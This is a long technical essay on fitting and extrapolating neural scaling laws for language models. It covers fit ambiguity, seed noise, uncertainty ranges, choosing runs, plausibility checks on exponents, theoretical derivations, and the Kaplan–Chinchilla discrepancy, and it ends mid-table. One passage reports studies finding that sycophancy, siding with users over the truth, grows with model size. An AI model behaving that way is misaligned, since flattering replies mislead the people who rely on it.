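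Mlodozeniec and Frei first fitted a power law with a floor to ten artificial losses between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2% random noise. They found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 300 times the largest fitted scale, the two curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. All the curves with errors within 1% of the minimum predicted losses between 0.12 and 0.24 at that scale.

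They built this example to be ambiguous. The true curve was two power laws joined at a bend, with an exponent of 0.47 before it and 0.33 after it, and no floor. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, that curve gives a loss of about 0.045, well below the range of forecasts. The range covers only good fits of the chosen form, so it can exclude the true loss when that form is wrong.

The real data came from four published scaling ladders, with 81 to 149 training runs each. One was a reconstruction of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and another came from Meta's Llama 3. For each ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points. They looked for other parameter settings that fitted the data at least as well as the procedure's result and gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. The extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute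 needed to reach a given loss.

Poor optimization explains part of that spread. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum, and when the standard fit is poor, many different curves can match its error. Using more starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 data, a grid of 32 found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. In another respect, the reported ranges are too narrow, because they come from a local search that can miss more extreme curves. Proving the exact range for a five-parameter law at such tight tolerances would have taken too much computing.

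The other main limitation is that each loss came from a single training run and the method has no model of the noise. The 1% tolerance is therefore arbitrary, and it is very strict for small datasets. In ordinary least squares with ten points and three parameters, the usual 95% confidence region includes settings whose squared error is up to about 2.9 times the minimum. With 120 points and five parameters, the limit is about 10% above the minimum. We can't tell which curves a dataset rules out without knowing how much a loss would change if somebody trained the same model again.

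### How much two identical runs differ

Training begins with random values for the network's parameters and usually presents the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs that differ only in seed end with slightly different losses. The limited amount of text used to measure the loss is a third source of noise, according to *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026).

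In well-run training, the differences between repeated runs are small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 across five models with 300 million parameters, each trained on 200 million tokens. Varying only the starting values gave 0.0076 and varying only the data order gave 0.0072, so either source alone produces nearly as much noise as both together. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little variation among five seeds of a model with 111 million parameters, except at the highest learning rate, where the loss sometimes spiked and some runs never fully recovered.

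Choshen and colleagues give a much larger figure, with reported losses varying by up to 3.5% between seeds. Because that is a maximum, occasional bad runs may account for much of the gap. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained models of five sizes with nine new seeds each and found mostly consistent training with a few outliers. A single outlier among five models can distort a fit badly. Choshen and colleagues found that one badly behaved model could ruin a fit, and that leaving out each model in turn and predicting it from the others didn't reveal which one was responsible.

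What five models can establish depends on how noisy their losses are. In the constructed example, the log-linear form missed the true losses by up to 0.087 and the power law without a floor by up to 0.072. Both misses are too large to blame on chance if the noise is 0.008, but unremarkable if it is 3.5%, or about 0.09 on a loss of 2.5. The floor is harder to determine than the form, because its standard error is almost five times the noise in a single loss, or about 0.04 with the smaller noise and 0.4 with the larger.

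Benchmark scores can be much noisier. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. It finds that accuracy varies greatly between seeds on most benchmarks, even when the data order is fixed, though HellaSwag is among the more stable. Few developers can afford to repeat their largest runs to measure this noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests instead measuring how much the score fluctuates over the last few snapshots of a single run.

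Poor tuning of settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, is worse than random noise because it always raises the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, estimated scaling laws from models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per scale, no scaling law was visible. It was clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Small models were also the most sensitive to their settings. If a developer gives every size the same small amount of tuning, the smallest models' losses will tend to be the most inflated, and the fitted curve will be too steep.

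### Reporting a range

The simplest way to show the uncertainty is the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many slightly altered copies of the data and measures how much the results vary. One version draws models at random from the original set, with repeats. Another keeps every model and shuffles the residuals among them. *M3* (2026), which describes a model of financial market activity, uses the second version on 20 losses from five model sizes and four amounts of data. Over 2,000 refits, the 90% intervals were 0.28 to 0.49 for α and 5.07 to 5.53 for the floor. Making a model ten times larger would reduce the size penalty to about half its value at the low end of the interval for α, and to about a third at the high end.

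These intervals assume that the form of the curve is correct. *M3* also warns that they leave out variation between repeated runs, since each combination of size and data was run only once. Bootstrapping breaks down with very few points. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls a bootstrap from three points "essentially degenerate" and uses four instead. Software failures can also make the intervals wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues published implausibly narrow intervals because their optimizer stopped too early.

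*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also objects that the bootstrap measures the uncertainty of the fitted curve but not how far new models scatter around it. The paper instead uses conformal prediction, which builds the range from past forecasting errors. A developer fits the curve to the smaller models, predicts the larger ones already trained, and uses the errors as the margin for the next forecast. These errors come from real extrapolation, but a 90% range needs at least nine of them, and the method assumes that the next extrapolation will be about as hard as the earlier ones.

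A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different parameter values are before seeing the data. It then weights each setting of the parameters by how well it explains the measured losses, and uses all the weighted settings to make a forecast. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) fits a power law with a floor in this way. Because the parameters are strongly correlated, it uses a sampling method designed to move along the long, narrow region of good fits. To forecast a single run, it adds the run's own noise to each sampled prediction. A Bayesian fit represents non-identification explicitly, but when the data do not determine the floor, the result depends largely on the prior.

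Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, built much more information into the prior. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, including some that bend and some that rise before falling again. They then trained a neural network to predict a probability distribution for the rest of a curve from its first part. The network makes each forecast in a single pass, without selecting one equation.

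The method's typical error was about 2.8% on real image-classification curves and 1.9% on language tasks, compared with 4.1% and 2.2% for the best conventional fit. Its confidence was also better calibrated than that of the other Bayesian methods on three of the four groups of datasets. On machine translation, where the curves are simple, ordinary Bayesian fitting of a single equation had a lower error, 1.4% compared with 2.5%.

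Lee and colleagues did not train the network to predict new bends after a falling stretch, because they considered such bends unpredictable and thought that allowing for them would make the ranges too wide. When a test curve fell and then rose, the network failed to predict the rise. Its ranges therefore describe the uncertainty if the current trend continues.

### Choosing the next model to train

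If several curves fit equally well, the most useful model to train next is one for which they predict different losses. Training several cheaper models may be more informative than spending the same money on the largest affordable one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, automated this choice with a method called SL².

SL² refits the law from 64 starting points after every run and keeps the distinct solutions that fit well. It then estimates the uncertainty of the forecast at the large target scale, counting both the disagreement between solutions and the uncertainty within each one. For every model the developer could train next, SL² calculates the expected reduction in this total uncertainty, adjusts it for the cost of the run, and picks the model with the highest result.

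Li and colleagues tested it on 65 scaling laws from eight areas, using existing collections of runs and revealing each result only when a method had selected it. They scored the methods by R-squared on held-out large-scale runs, counting anything below −1 as −1. At the final budget, which was 10% of the full cost for six areas and 50% for the other two, the scores averaged over the eight areas as follows:

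| How the method chose runs | Average held-out R-squared |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 |
| To pin down the law's parameters | 0.61 |
| To pin down the large-scale forecast, from one solution | 0.77 |
| SL²: the same aim, from several solutions | 0.79 |
| No choice: all available runs | 0.71 |

Most of the gain comes from targeting the forecast instead of the parameters. This makes sense if a change in one parameter can offset a change in another, because the forecast can then be accurate while the floor and exponent remain uncertain. Keeping track of several solutions added only 0.02 on average at this budget.

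A selection of runs can beat the full set. Li and colleagues attribute this to the laws being only approximately right, so that many small runs can pull the curve away from the trend at large scale. Simply dropping the runs that used the least compute doesn't achieve the same result, as fits to the half that used the most compute averaged 0.61.

SL² scored only 0.22, below its average, when predicting how loss depends on learning rate and batch size, and using all the data gave 0.04. For one law from that task, Li and colleagues fitted the 12% of runs that used the least compute from 2,048 starting points and found many separate solutions. Those with low error on the fitted runs often had high error on the large ones. They also warn that SL² may be unreliable when performance changes abruptly at a scale beyond the runs the compute budget allows and the chosen form cannot represent the change.

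## What the sign and size of an exponent can rule out

When several curves fit the same models about equally well, a forecaster can still reject those that conflict with what people know apart from the measured points. A physically plausible curve passes five checks:

1. Its predictions stay within the score's bounds. A loss can't be negative, and an accuracy can't exceed 100%.
2. More of a useful input doesn't make the predicted score worse.
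3. Its predictions make sense for unlimited data, unlimited model size, or both.
4. Each exponent has a reasonable sign and size.
5. It doesn't contradict other laws fitted separately to similar models.

How much a failure matters depends on how far beyond the data the forecast extends. The linear form in the invented example failed the first check only one factor of ten beyond the data, so it is useless. The floorless power laws that Kaplan and colleagues fitted must be wrong for unlimited compute, but they could still be accurate for the next few factors of ten.

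### Building a curve from its limits

The same checks can guide the choice of form before anyone fits it. Kaplan and colleagues wanted a single equation, L(N, D), for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on a dataset of D tokens. They chose it by three principles:

1. A change in how the text is split into tokens should multiply the loss by a constant factor, so the equation must allow for such a factor.
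2. As N grows without limit, the equation must turn into the law for data alone. As D grows without limit, it must turn into the law for size alone.
3. At very large D, the effect of limited data must be a series in whole-number powers of 1/D.

This gave

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

where N_c and D_c are constants that depend on the tokens used. If N is unlimited, the first term vanishes and leaves (D_c/D)^(α_D). If D is unlimited, the second vanishes and leaves (N_c/N)^(α_N).

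The argument for whole-number powers is that overfitting comes from chance features of the training data, and their variance shrinks as 1/D. This principle ruled out a more symmetrical equation that would have needed another adjustable parameter. But Kaplan and colleagues admitted that it had much weaker theoretical support than the other two principles, and they called the good fit the most important justification for their equation. Their caution was sensible, because the two-input law that Hoffmann and colleagues later introduced has become the usual choice despite breaking this principle. Its data penalty shrinks as about D^(−0.28), which is not a whole-number power.

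Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, also started from limits. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity to detect, say, a false statement. They measured its error as the chance of ranking a random pair of examples the wrong way round, which is 0.5 for a probe that guesses. With few labelled examples every probe was near 0.5, and with many it levelled off at a floor that was lower for larger models. So they wrote the error as the floor, F, plus whatever remained of the distance between 0.5 and F:

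error = F + (0.5 − F) · B / (B + D√N), with F = A·N^(−α)

Here D is the number of labels and N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Even this law fails for very small models. With the fitted values A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, F rises above 0.5 for models with fewer than about 4 million parameters, so the law predicts that a probe does worse than guessing and that extra labels make it worse still. This doesn't matter in practice because the smallest model used had 500 million parameters.

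### Two laws that cross

Comparing separately fitted laws can expose an error that neither fit would show alone. Kaplan and colleagues found a conflict between two of their own laws. In their law for compute, the loss falls as C^(−0.050) when training uses the compute C as efficiently as possible. By their estimate, the amount of data D needed for such training grows only as C^0.26. In their law for data, the loss falls as D^(−0.095), which is then only about C^(−0.025). The loss in the law for compute falls faster, so it must eventually drop below the lowest loss that the law for data allows.

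"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that its two loss trends cross at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats, though these values could be off by a factor of ten either way. The paper suggests that the crossing might mark the point where a model has learned everything reliable that text can teach it. A simpler explanation is that at least one exponent was wrong. Chinchilla, trained two years later, used about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is already close to the estimated crossing.

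### What a negative exponent would mean

In the law L = E + A·N^(−α), with A positive, α = −0.1 would multiply the part of the loss above E by 10^0.1, or 1.26, for every tenfold increase in N, so loss would grow without limit as models got larger. The first thing to check is whether the paper leaves the minus sign out of its formula, as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) does, because a negative exponent then means that loss falls as N increases.

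A fitting program can also return a negative α together with a negative A. The predicted loss then falls with scale, but ever faster on log-linear axes, until it passes zero. With few models, noise can easily produce this result. If three models each use ten times the compute of the one before, a power law with a floor passes exactly through their losses, L₁, L₂ and L₃, and its exponent satisfies

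10^α = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₂ − L₃)

α is positive only if the first tenfold increase reduced the loss by more than the second did. In the constructed example, where the true exponent is 0.15, the three smallest models have losses of 3.00, 2.62 and 2.35, so the two reductions are 0.38 and 0.27. If each loss had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the second measured reduction would be larger than the first about 18% of the time, and the fitted α would be negative even though the true loss still falls with scale.

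An α just above zero can be equally misleading. When α is small, C^(−α) is approximately 1 − α·ln C, so

E + A·C^(−α) ≈ (E + A) − A·α·ln C

A fit with α = 0.001, a very large A and a very negative E is effectively a straight line in the logarithm of compute, even though its exponent has the right sign.

### When data and size grow together

With two inputs, the sign can come out wrong even if the noise is tiny. Suppose the loss follows L = K·N^(−a)·D^(−b), and a developer trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives

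L = K·20^(−b)·N^(−(a+b))

Suppose loss follows K·N^(−a)·D^(−b), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If every model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the slope of log loss against log N depends only on a + b, and K can absorb the factor 20^(−b). If the sum is 0.1, then a = 0.05 and b = 0.05 fit the losses exactly as well as a = −0.1 and b = 0.2, even though the second pair implies that larger models do worse on the same amount of data. Training more models at the same ratio can't distinguish the two pairs.

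Statisticians call this collinearity. Real ratios usually vary a little, so the program does return a single answer, but that answer depends mostly on noise. If the models span a factor of 10,000 in size while the ratio varies only between 15 and 25, the estimate of each exponent will be about 18 times as uncertain as the estimate of their sum.

The two-input law, L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), has the same problem. If α and β are equal, substituting D = 20N turns it into

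L = E + (A + B·20^(−α))·N^(−α)

and only the combined constant in brackets affects the losses. These two invented laws, both with α = β = 0.3, give identical losses for every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows the part of the loss above the floor.

| Constants | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Ten times the parameters, same data | Ten times the data, same parameters |
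|---|---|---|---|
| A = 400, B = 400 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| A = −48, B = 1,500 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.51 |

A developer who trusted the second law would never build a larger model.

A difference between α and β helps only a little to separate the two penalties. Kricheli and colleagues proved that the fit rapidly loses stability as the exponents approach each other. They calculated that, with the exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, models at a single ratio would leave the confidence interval for A about ten thousand times as wide as the one for the combined constant.

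The choice of runs to fit affects how developers spend money. In one experiment on models trained on Wikipedia, runs at fixed ratios implied that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.36, while a full grid of model and data sizes implied C^0.68. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 2.3 times as large by the first estimate and 4.8 times as large by the second. The grid's estimate may also be wrong, because its fitted loss floor was zero, the lowest value the program allowed.

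If all models have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, Kricheli and colleagues recommend reporting only the combined constant. To separate the effects of size and data, a developer can split the runs between two widely spaced ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. Kricheli and colleagues also screened 24 published studies and found that the ratios in 13 of them varied too little to meet their target. Most of the 13 missed it by less than a factor of four, which makes the split between size and data uncertain but doesn't make the whole fit useless. The study by Hoffmann and colleagues easily met the target, with ratios from 0.04 to 341.

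### When more really is worse

A negative exponent can also be correct, for example when a model trains on the same data many times. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on repeated passes over small parts of their dataset. The loss on new text typically followed the curve for unlimited data at first, then departed from it as the model overfitted. With the smallest part, about 20 million tokens, one pass took only 40 updates, and overfitting began very early. Their law for data holds because they stopped each run once its loss on new text no longer fell. Someone who let every run continue and counted each repeated token as new data could correctly find that more "data" raised the loss.

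Kaplan and colleagues' expectation that larger models do better also depends on stopping training early and tuning all models in the same way. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) point out in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that with a finite dataset, the power law in model size ends once the networks start to overfit, as happened in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

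Inverse scaling means that a score gets worse as models grow. Wu and Wei cite earlier studies in which sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user over the truth, increased with model size. The loss can keep falling in such cases, because it measures how well a model predicts text, and a reply that flatters the user may be a good prediction. It is therefore much safer to expect scale to improve the loss than to expect it to improve other scores.

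Loss can also rise with size across a collection of released models while falling with size in every family, if the newer models are smaller but better trained than the older ones. Before accepting a negative exponent as inverse scaling, an analyst should check the mix of families, the number of passes over the data, and whether N and D rose together. If none of these explains the negative sign and it persists in new runs, the expected sign is probably wrong.

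### What the size of an exponent means in practice

An exponent for compute determines how quickly the reducible loss, L − E, shrinks:

| Exponent α | Fall in reducible loss per tenfold compute | Compute needed to halve it | Share left after a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times | 50% |
| 0.15 | 29% | about 100 times | 13% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 4 times | 0.1% |
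| 1 | 90% | 2 times | 0.0001% |

These figures rule out large exponents for language models. Suppose a small model's loss is 1.3 nats above the floor, as in the constructed example. With an exponent of 0.5, a millionfold increase in compute would bring the loss to within 0.0013 nats of the floor. That gap is smaller than the typical difference between two runs with the same settings, so progress would have visibly stopped. But Kaplan and colleagues saw the loss keep falling over about eight orders of magnitude in compute.

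An exponent of 0.5 may still be reasonable for some other input, so comparisons need a common unit. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) estimates that the number of parameters in the models used by Hoffmann and colleagues grew as width to the power 2.52, where width is the number of values a network uses to represent each token. An exponent of 0.35 for parameters therefore becomes 0.88 for width. The same law has an exponent of only about 0.15 for compute, when compute is split optimally between model size and data.

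### Leaving out the floor shrinks the exponent

The exponent also depends on whether the law includes a floor. On log-log axes, a power law without one has the same slope everywhere, but the slope of L = E + A·C^(−α) changes along the curve. We can find it by differentiating:

dL/dC = −α·A·C^(−α−1)

Multiplying by C/L gives the slope on log-log axes:

d(log L)/d(log C) = −α·A·C^(−α)/L = −α·(L − E)/L

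The apparent exponent is therefore α(L − E)/L, the true exponent times the share of the loss above the floor. In the five-point example, with α = 0.15 and E = 1.7, it drops from 0.065 at the smallest model to 0.024 at the largest. The fit without a floor gave 0.042, which is between these two values.

If about a third of the models' loss lies above the floor, a law with a floor and an exponent of 0.15 can describe the same models as a floorless law with an exponent of 0.05. The two laws' forecasts conflict only when extrapolated far enough for the floor to matter. Because the two exponents can differ this much for the same models, it is a mistake to test a theory about L − E, the loss above the floor, against an exponent from a floorless fit.

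### Where theories get their exponents

The simplest theoretical exponent is 1/2, which comes from the statistics of averages. The average of D independent measurements has a typical error proportional to D^(−1/2), because the variance of an average is the variance of one measurement divided by D. A score proportional to an estimation error falls at the same rate, as long as the number of quantities to estimate stays fixed.

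Loss usually behaves differently because, near the minimum of a smooth loss, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the error. If the error shrinks as D^(−1/2), the excess loss shrinks as D^(−1), an exponent of 1. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) call this the variance-limited regime. It occurs when either the amount of data or the network size stays fixed and the other becomes very large. If the network's predictions settle smoothly towards a limit, the remaining loss should shrink as 1/D when data grow, or as 1/width when the network grows. They found exponents close to 1 across several architectures and datasets. The number of parameters in a deep network is roughly proportional to the square of the width, so an exponent of 1 for width is 1/2 for parameters.

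An exponent of 1 is little help in judging how far scaling can go. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls this exponent "trivial" and explains that one input is always the bottleneck. Increasing the other input lowers the loss quickly, but only to a plateau set by the bottleneck. If a fitted exponent is near 1, the fitted "floor" may therefore be such a plateau, which would drop if the bottleneck input grew.

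#### Dividing up the data

The exponent of the bottleneck input depends on the data. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a network reduces its inputs to a few features that matter for the task. The intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which these features vary.

1. A network with N parameters can divide the d-dimensional space into roughly N small cells. Each cell has sides of length s = N^(−1/d), so halving s takes 2^d times as many parameters.
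2. Within a cell, the network approximates the true function by a flat sloping piece. Many networks use a simple operation called ReLU, which makes their output piecewise linear.
3. A straight piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s².
4. The squared error is then proportional to s⁴, which is N^(−4/d). The usual loss for language models scales in the same way near its minimum.

This gives an exponent of 4/d. It is a lower bound, because a network can do better if the true function has a simple structure. Bahri and colleagues argue that the same kind of exponent should apply to dataset size D, because the distance from a new example to its nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). Both arguments assume that the function is smooth and that the other input is effectively unlimited.

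The theory works very well on artificial tasks. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate randomly generated ones with a chosen number of inputs, and 4/α came out almost equal to the measured dimension. For language models, the parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, well short of the measured dimension of at least 90. That exponent also came from a fit without a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor and obtained an exponent of about 0.34, which implies a dimension of only about 12, even further from 90. Both exponents satisfy the theory's lower bound, but at 4/90, or about 0.04, that bound rules out very little.

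#### Newer theories

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the exponent for data from two measurable decay rates in text. Uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−γ) when a reader sees the n preceding tokens, and the statistical link between two tokens weakens as n^(−κ) when they are n tokens apart.

In a dataset of D tokens, sampling noise in the measured links between tokens is proportional to D^(−1/2). A model can learn to use tokens at distance n only if the link, n^(−κ), is stronger than this noise, so its useful context extends to about n = D^(1/(2κ)). Substituting this distance into n^(−γ) gives a loss that falls as D^(−γ/(2κ)).

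The formula predicts an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, and 0.141 ± 0.025 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The exponents measured by training models were consistent with these predictions across all eight measured points on WikiText and as many as ten out of twelve on TinyStories. No other theory had predicted an exponent for a real text dataset this closely, and the researchers did not tune the formula to the curves it was meant to predict.

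The test is limited because the useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can use more than 100,000. The researchers also estimated γ from trained models without subtracting a floor. If the floor matters, it flattens the curves for context and data together, and the formula can still hold. The match is therefore good evidence that more data lets models use more context over this range, but weaker evidence about how the loss behaves far beyond it.

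*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the neural scaling law from Zipf's law, an older regularity of language that describes how word frequency falls with rank. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, that vocabulary grows as a power of text length, and then to a similar power law for the total information in a text. Adding limits on data, parameters and compute gives the scaling law. The paper lists the assumptions each step needs, but the values of the exponents in real language remain unexplained.

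Liu and colleagues study how loss depends on a model's width. A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens with a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' representations overlap, which is called superposition. When many directions share m dimensions, their average squared overlap can't be much smaller than 1/m. The overlaps cause errors, so the loss above its floor should also fall as 1/m. The loss did fall this way in a small artificial model, for a wide range of word frequencies. For four families of public language models, Liu and colleagues fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

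The exponent is close to 1, but the variance-limited theory also predicts 1 for width, through a different mechanism. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the measurements concern the model's output layer and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. It proposes testing whether measured overlaps predict how the loss changes when the width or the data changes. Successful predictions would be much stronger evidence than a matching exponent.

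### What fitted exponents look like

Measured exponents vary widely, and some of the variation comes from differences in form and units.

| Study | Score and input | Floor in the law? | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | loss, parameters | no | 0.076 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | loss, tokens | no | 0.095 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | loss, compute | no | 0.050 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | loss, parameters | yes | 0.34 |
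| Hoffmann and colleagues | loss, tokens | yes | 0.28 |
| Liu and colleagues | loss, width | yes | 0.91 |
| Wu and Wei | probe error, parameters | no | 0.10 to 0.40 |

The last row covers five model families. The exponent for one family was fitted to three model sizes and the exponent for another to only two, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. Sharma and Kaplan cite an exponent of about 0.5 for parameters in image classification.

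How researchers choose their training data can also change the exponent. Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, studied neural networks that predict the energies and forces in groups of atoms. For each network design, they selected training examples by ten methods, and the resulting data exponents differed by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Methods that did badly with small datasets sometimes gave a fitted error floor near zero, which the researchers consider false. A steep early improvement can make it look as though the error will keep falling forever.

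For language models, a compute exponent of 0.05 or 0.2 is unremarkable and is not a good reason to reject a curve. An exponent of 0.8 is suspicious, but people rarely fit such a value to a whole range of models. Checking the exponent's size is therefore better for catching mistakes than for choosing between serious rivals.

### How far to trust the checks

The theories that predict exponents may not apply to the models in question. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how they carry over to language models, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three distinct explanations for scaling in the regime where one input is the bottleneck. This uncertainty is a good reason not to reject a curve because its exponent is 0.12 when some theory predicts 0.18. The checks on bounds and limits still apply, because they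 don't depend on any of these theories.

Fitted exponents don't provide a firm standard either. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that they are not necessarily universal and that the form of the laws may be an artifact of overly constrained fits. If most researchers fit power laws without a floor, small exponents will seem normal, and the size check will favor more laws of that form. The remedy is to compare exponents only between laws with the same form and the same input.

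People also build the checks into the fitting program, for example by allowing only positive values of α. This can hide a bad fit. If a negative exponent would fit the losses best, the program will stop at zero or a tiny positive number, and the published law will look plausible. The grid fit with a floor of exactly zero had the same symptom. Constraints are still useful when data are scarce, because they prevent absurd forecasts. But the analyst should report any value that ends at its limit, and also fit the law without the constraint. If the unconstrained curve fits much better, the constraint was hiding a problem with either the data or the form.

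A statistically significant exponent can still be much too large or have the wrong sign. An exponent is significant at the 5% level if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. With few models the standard error is large, so only a large estimate can pass. Suppose the true exponent is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.1. About 8% of studies would get a significant result. The significant estimates would average 0.24 in absolute size, almost five times the true value, and about one in eleven would have the wrong sign. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call these type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014).

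Scaling studies are prone to this bias when researchers fit many families or tasks and present only those with a clear trend. In the five-model example, the standard error of the exponent would be about 0.03 if each loss had a random error of 0.03. It would be about 0.09 if each loss had an error of 0.09, which is near the largest variation between seeds that Choshen and colleagues report. With the smaller error, a true exponent of 0.15 would nearly always be significant, so selection would add little bias. With the larger one, fewer than half of the studies would reach significance, and the significant estimates would average about 0.24. Reporting every fit with its interval, including the unclear ones, largely removes the bias. Checking whether an estimate is plausible given results from similar models also helps, since a significant exponent of 0.24 from five noisy runs is probably too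 high.

The larger weakness is that many wrong curves pass these checks. The four curves with different floors all came close to the five constructed losses. They also stay positive, fall with scale, level off above zero and have plausible exponents, yet their forecasts for the largest scale differ by almost half a nat.

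## The Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents as a test case

The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws are the best-documented example of laws that fit closely and still conflict. They disagree about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best number of parameters, N, grows with compute, C, as about C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5 in 2022, and their law is usually named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it. Since C ≈ 6ND, if N grows as C^a, the number of training tokens, D, grows as C^(1−a). With ten times the compute, the Kaplan law calls for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times the data, while the Chinchilla law calls for about 3.2 times as much of both.

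### Two designs and their advice

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Their paper doesn't give the total number of runs. Most runs followed the same schedule of 250,000 updates on batches of about 524,000 tokens, or 131 billion tokens per run. They used the loss partway through a run as an estimate of the loss after shorter training. The best model size for a compute budget C grew as C^0.88. They knew that their batches were too large for efficient training at small scale, so they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches. This adjustment lowered the exponent to 0.73.

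Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and matched each schedule to the length of the run. They estimated the exponent in three ways:

1. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the model whose training curve had the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the sizes of these models. The exponent was 0.50.
2. They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. For each budget they fitted a parabola to the loss as a function of log N and took its lowest point as the best size. The exponent was 0.49.
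3. They fitted the two-input law, L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), to all the final losses and calculated the best split from it. The exponent was 0.46.

The table compares the advice for two compute budgets. The larger was used to train Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters. The Chinchilla rows use the first method.

| Budget | Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
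|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Kaplan | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 8 |
| 10^21 FLOP | Chinchilla | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 20 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | Kaplan | about 490 billion | about 200 billion | 0.4 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | Chinchilla | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |

The recommended sizes differ by a factor of 1.6 at the smaller budget, which is close to the scale of the experiments, but by a factor of seven at Gopher's budget.

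Hoffmann and colleagues tested the smaller budget by training one model near each recommended size, and the one near their own recommendation had the lower loss. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because a corrected version of the Chinchilla law, discussed below, predicts a gap of only about 0.008 nats between the two. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that losses vary by roughly 0.02 nats between random seeds, although later experiments at similar losses found much less variation.

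Chinchilla itself was a better test. With 70 billion parameters and the same training compute as Gopher, it correctly answered 67.6% of the exam-style questions in the MMLU benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text, so the split between size and data may not explain all of the gain.

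The corrected law also gives a rough estimate of how much the wrong exponent would raise the loss. At Gopher's compute budget, a model with 490 billion parameters would have a loss about 0.04 nats higher than the best model. With the best split between parameters and training data, a model could reach the same loss using less than a third of the compute.

### Correcting one setting at a time

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning-rate schedule. They hadn't shown that a mismatched schedule changes the exponent as well as the loss. Two years later, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and several others. They first reproduced the old result with 16 model sizes between 5 and 901 million parameters, then corrected the method step by step. They used more than 900 training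 runs on two text collections. These are the results for one of them, RefinedWeb:

| Method | Exponent for N | R-squared | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer | 0.706 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
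| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

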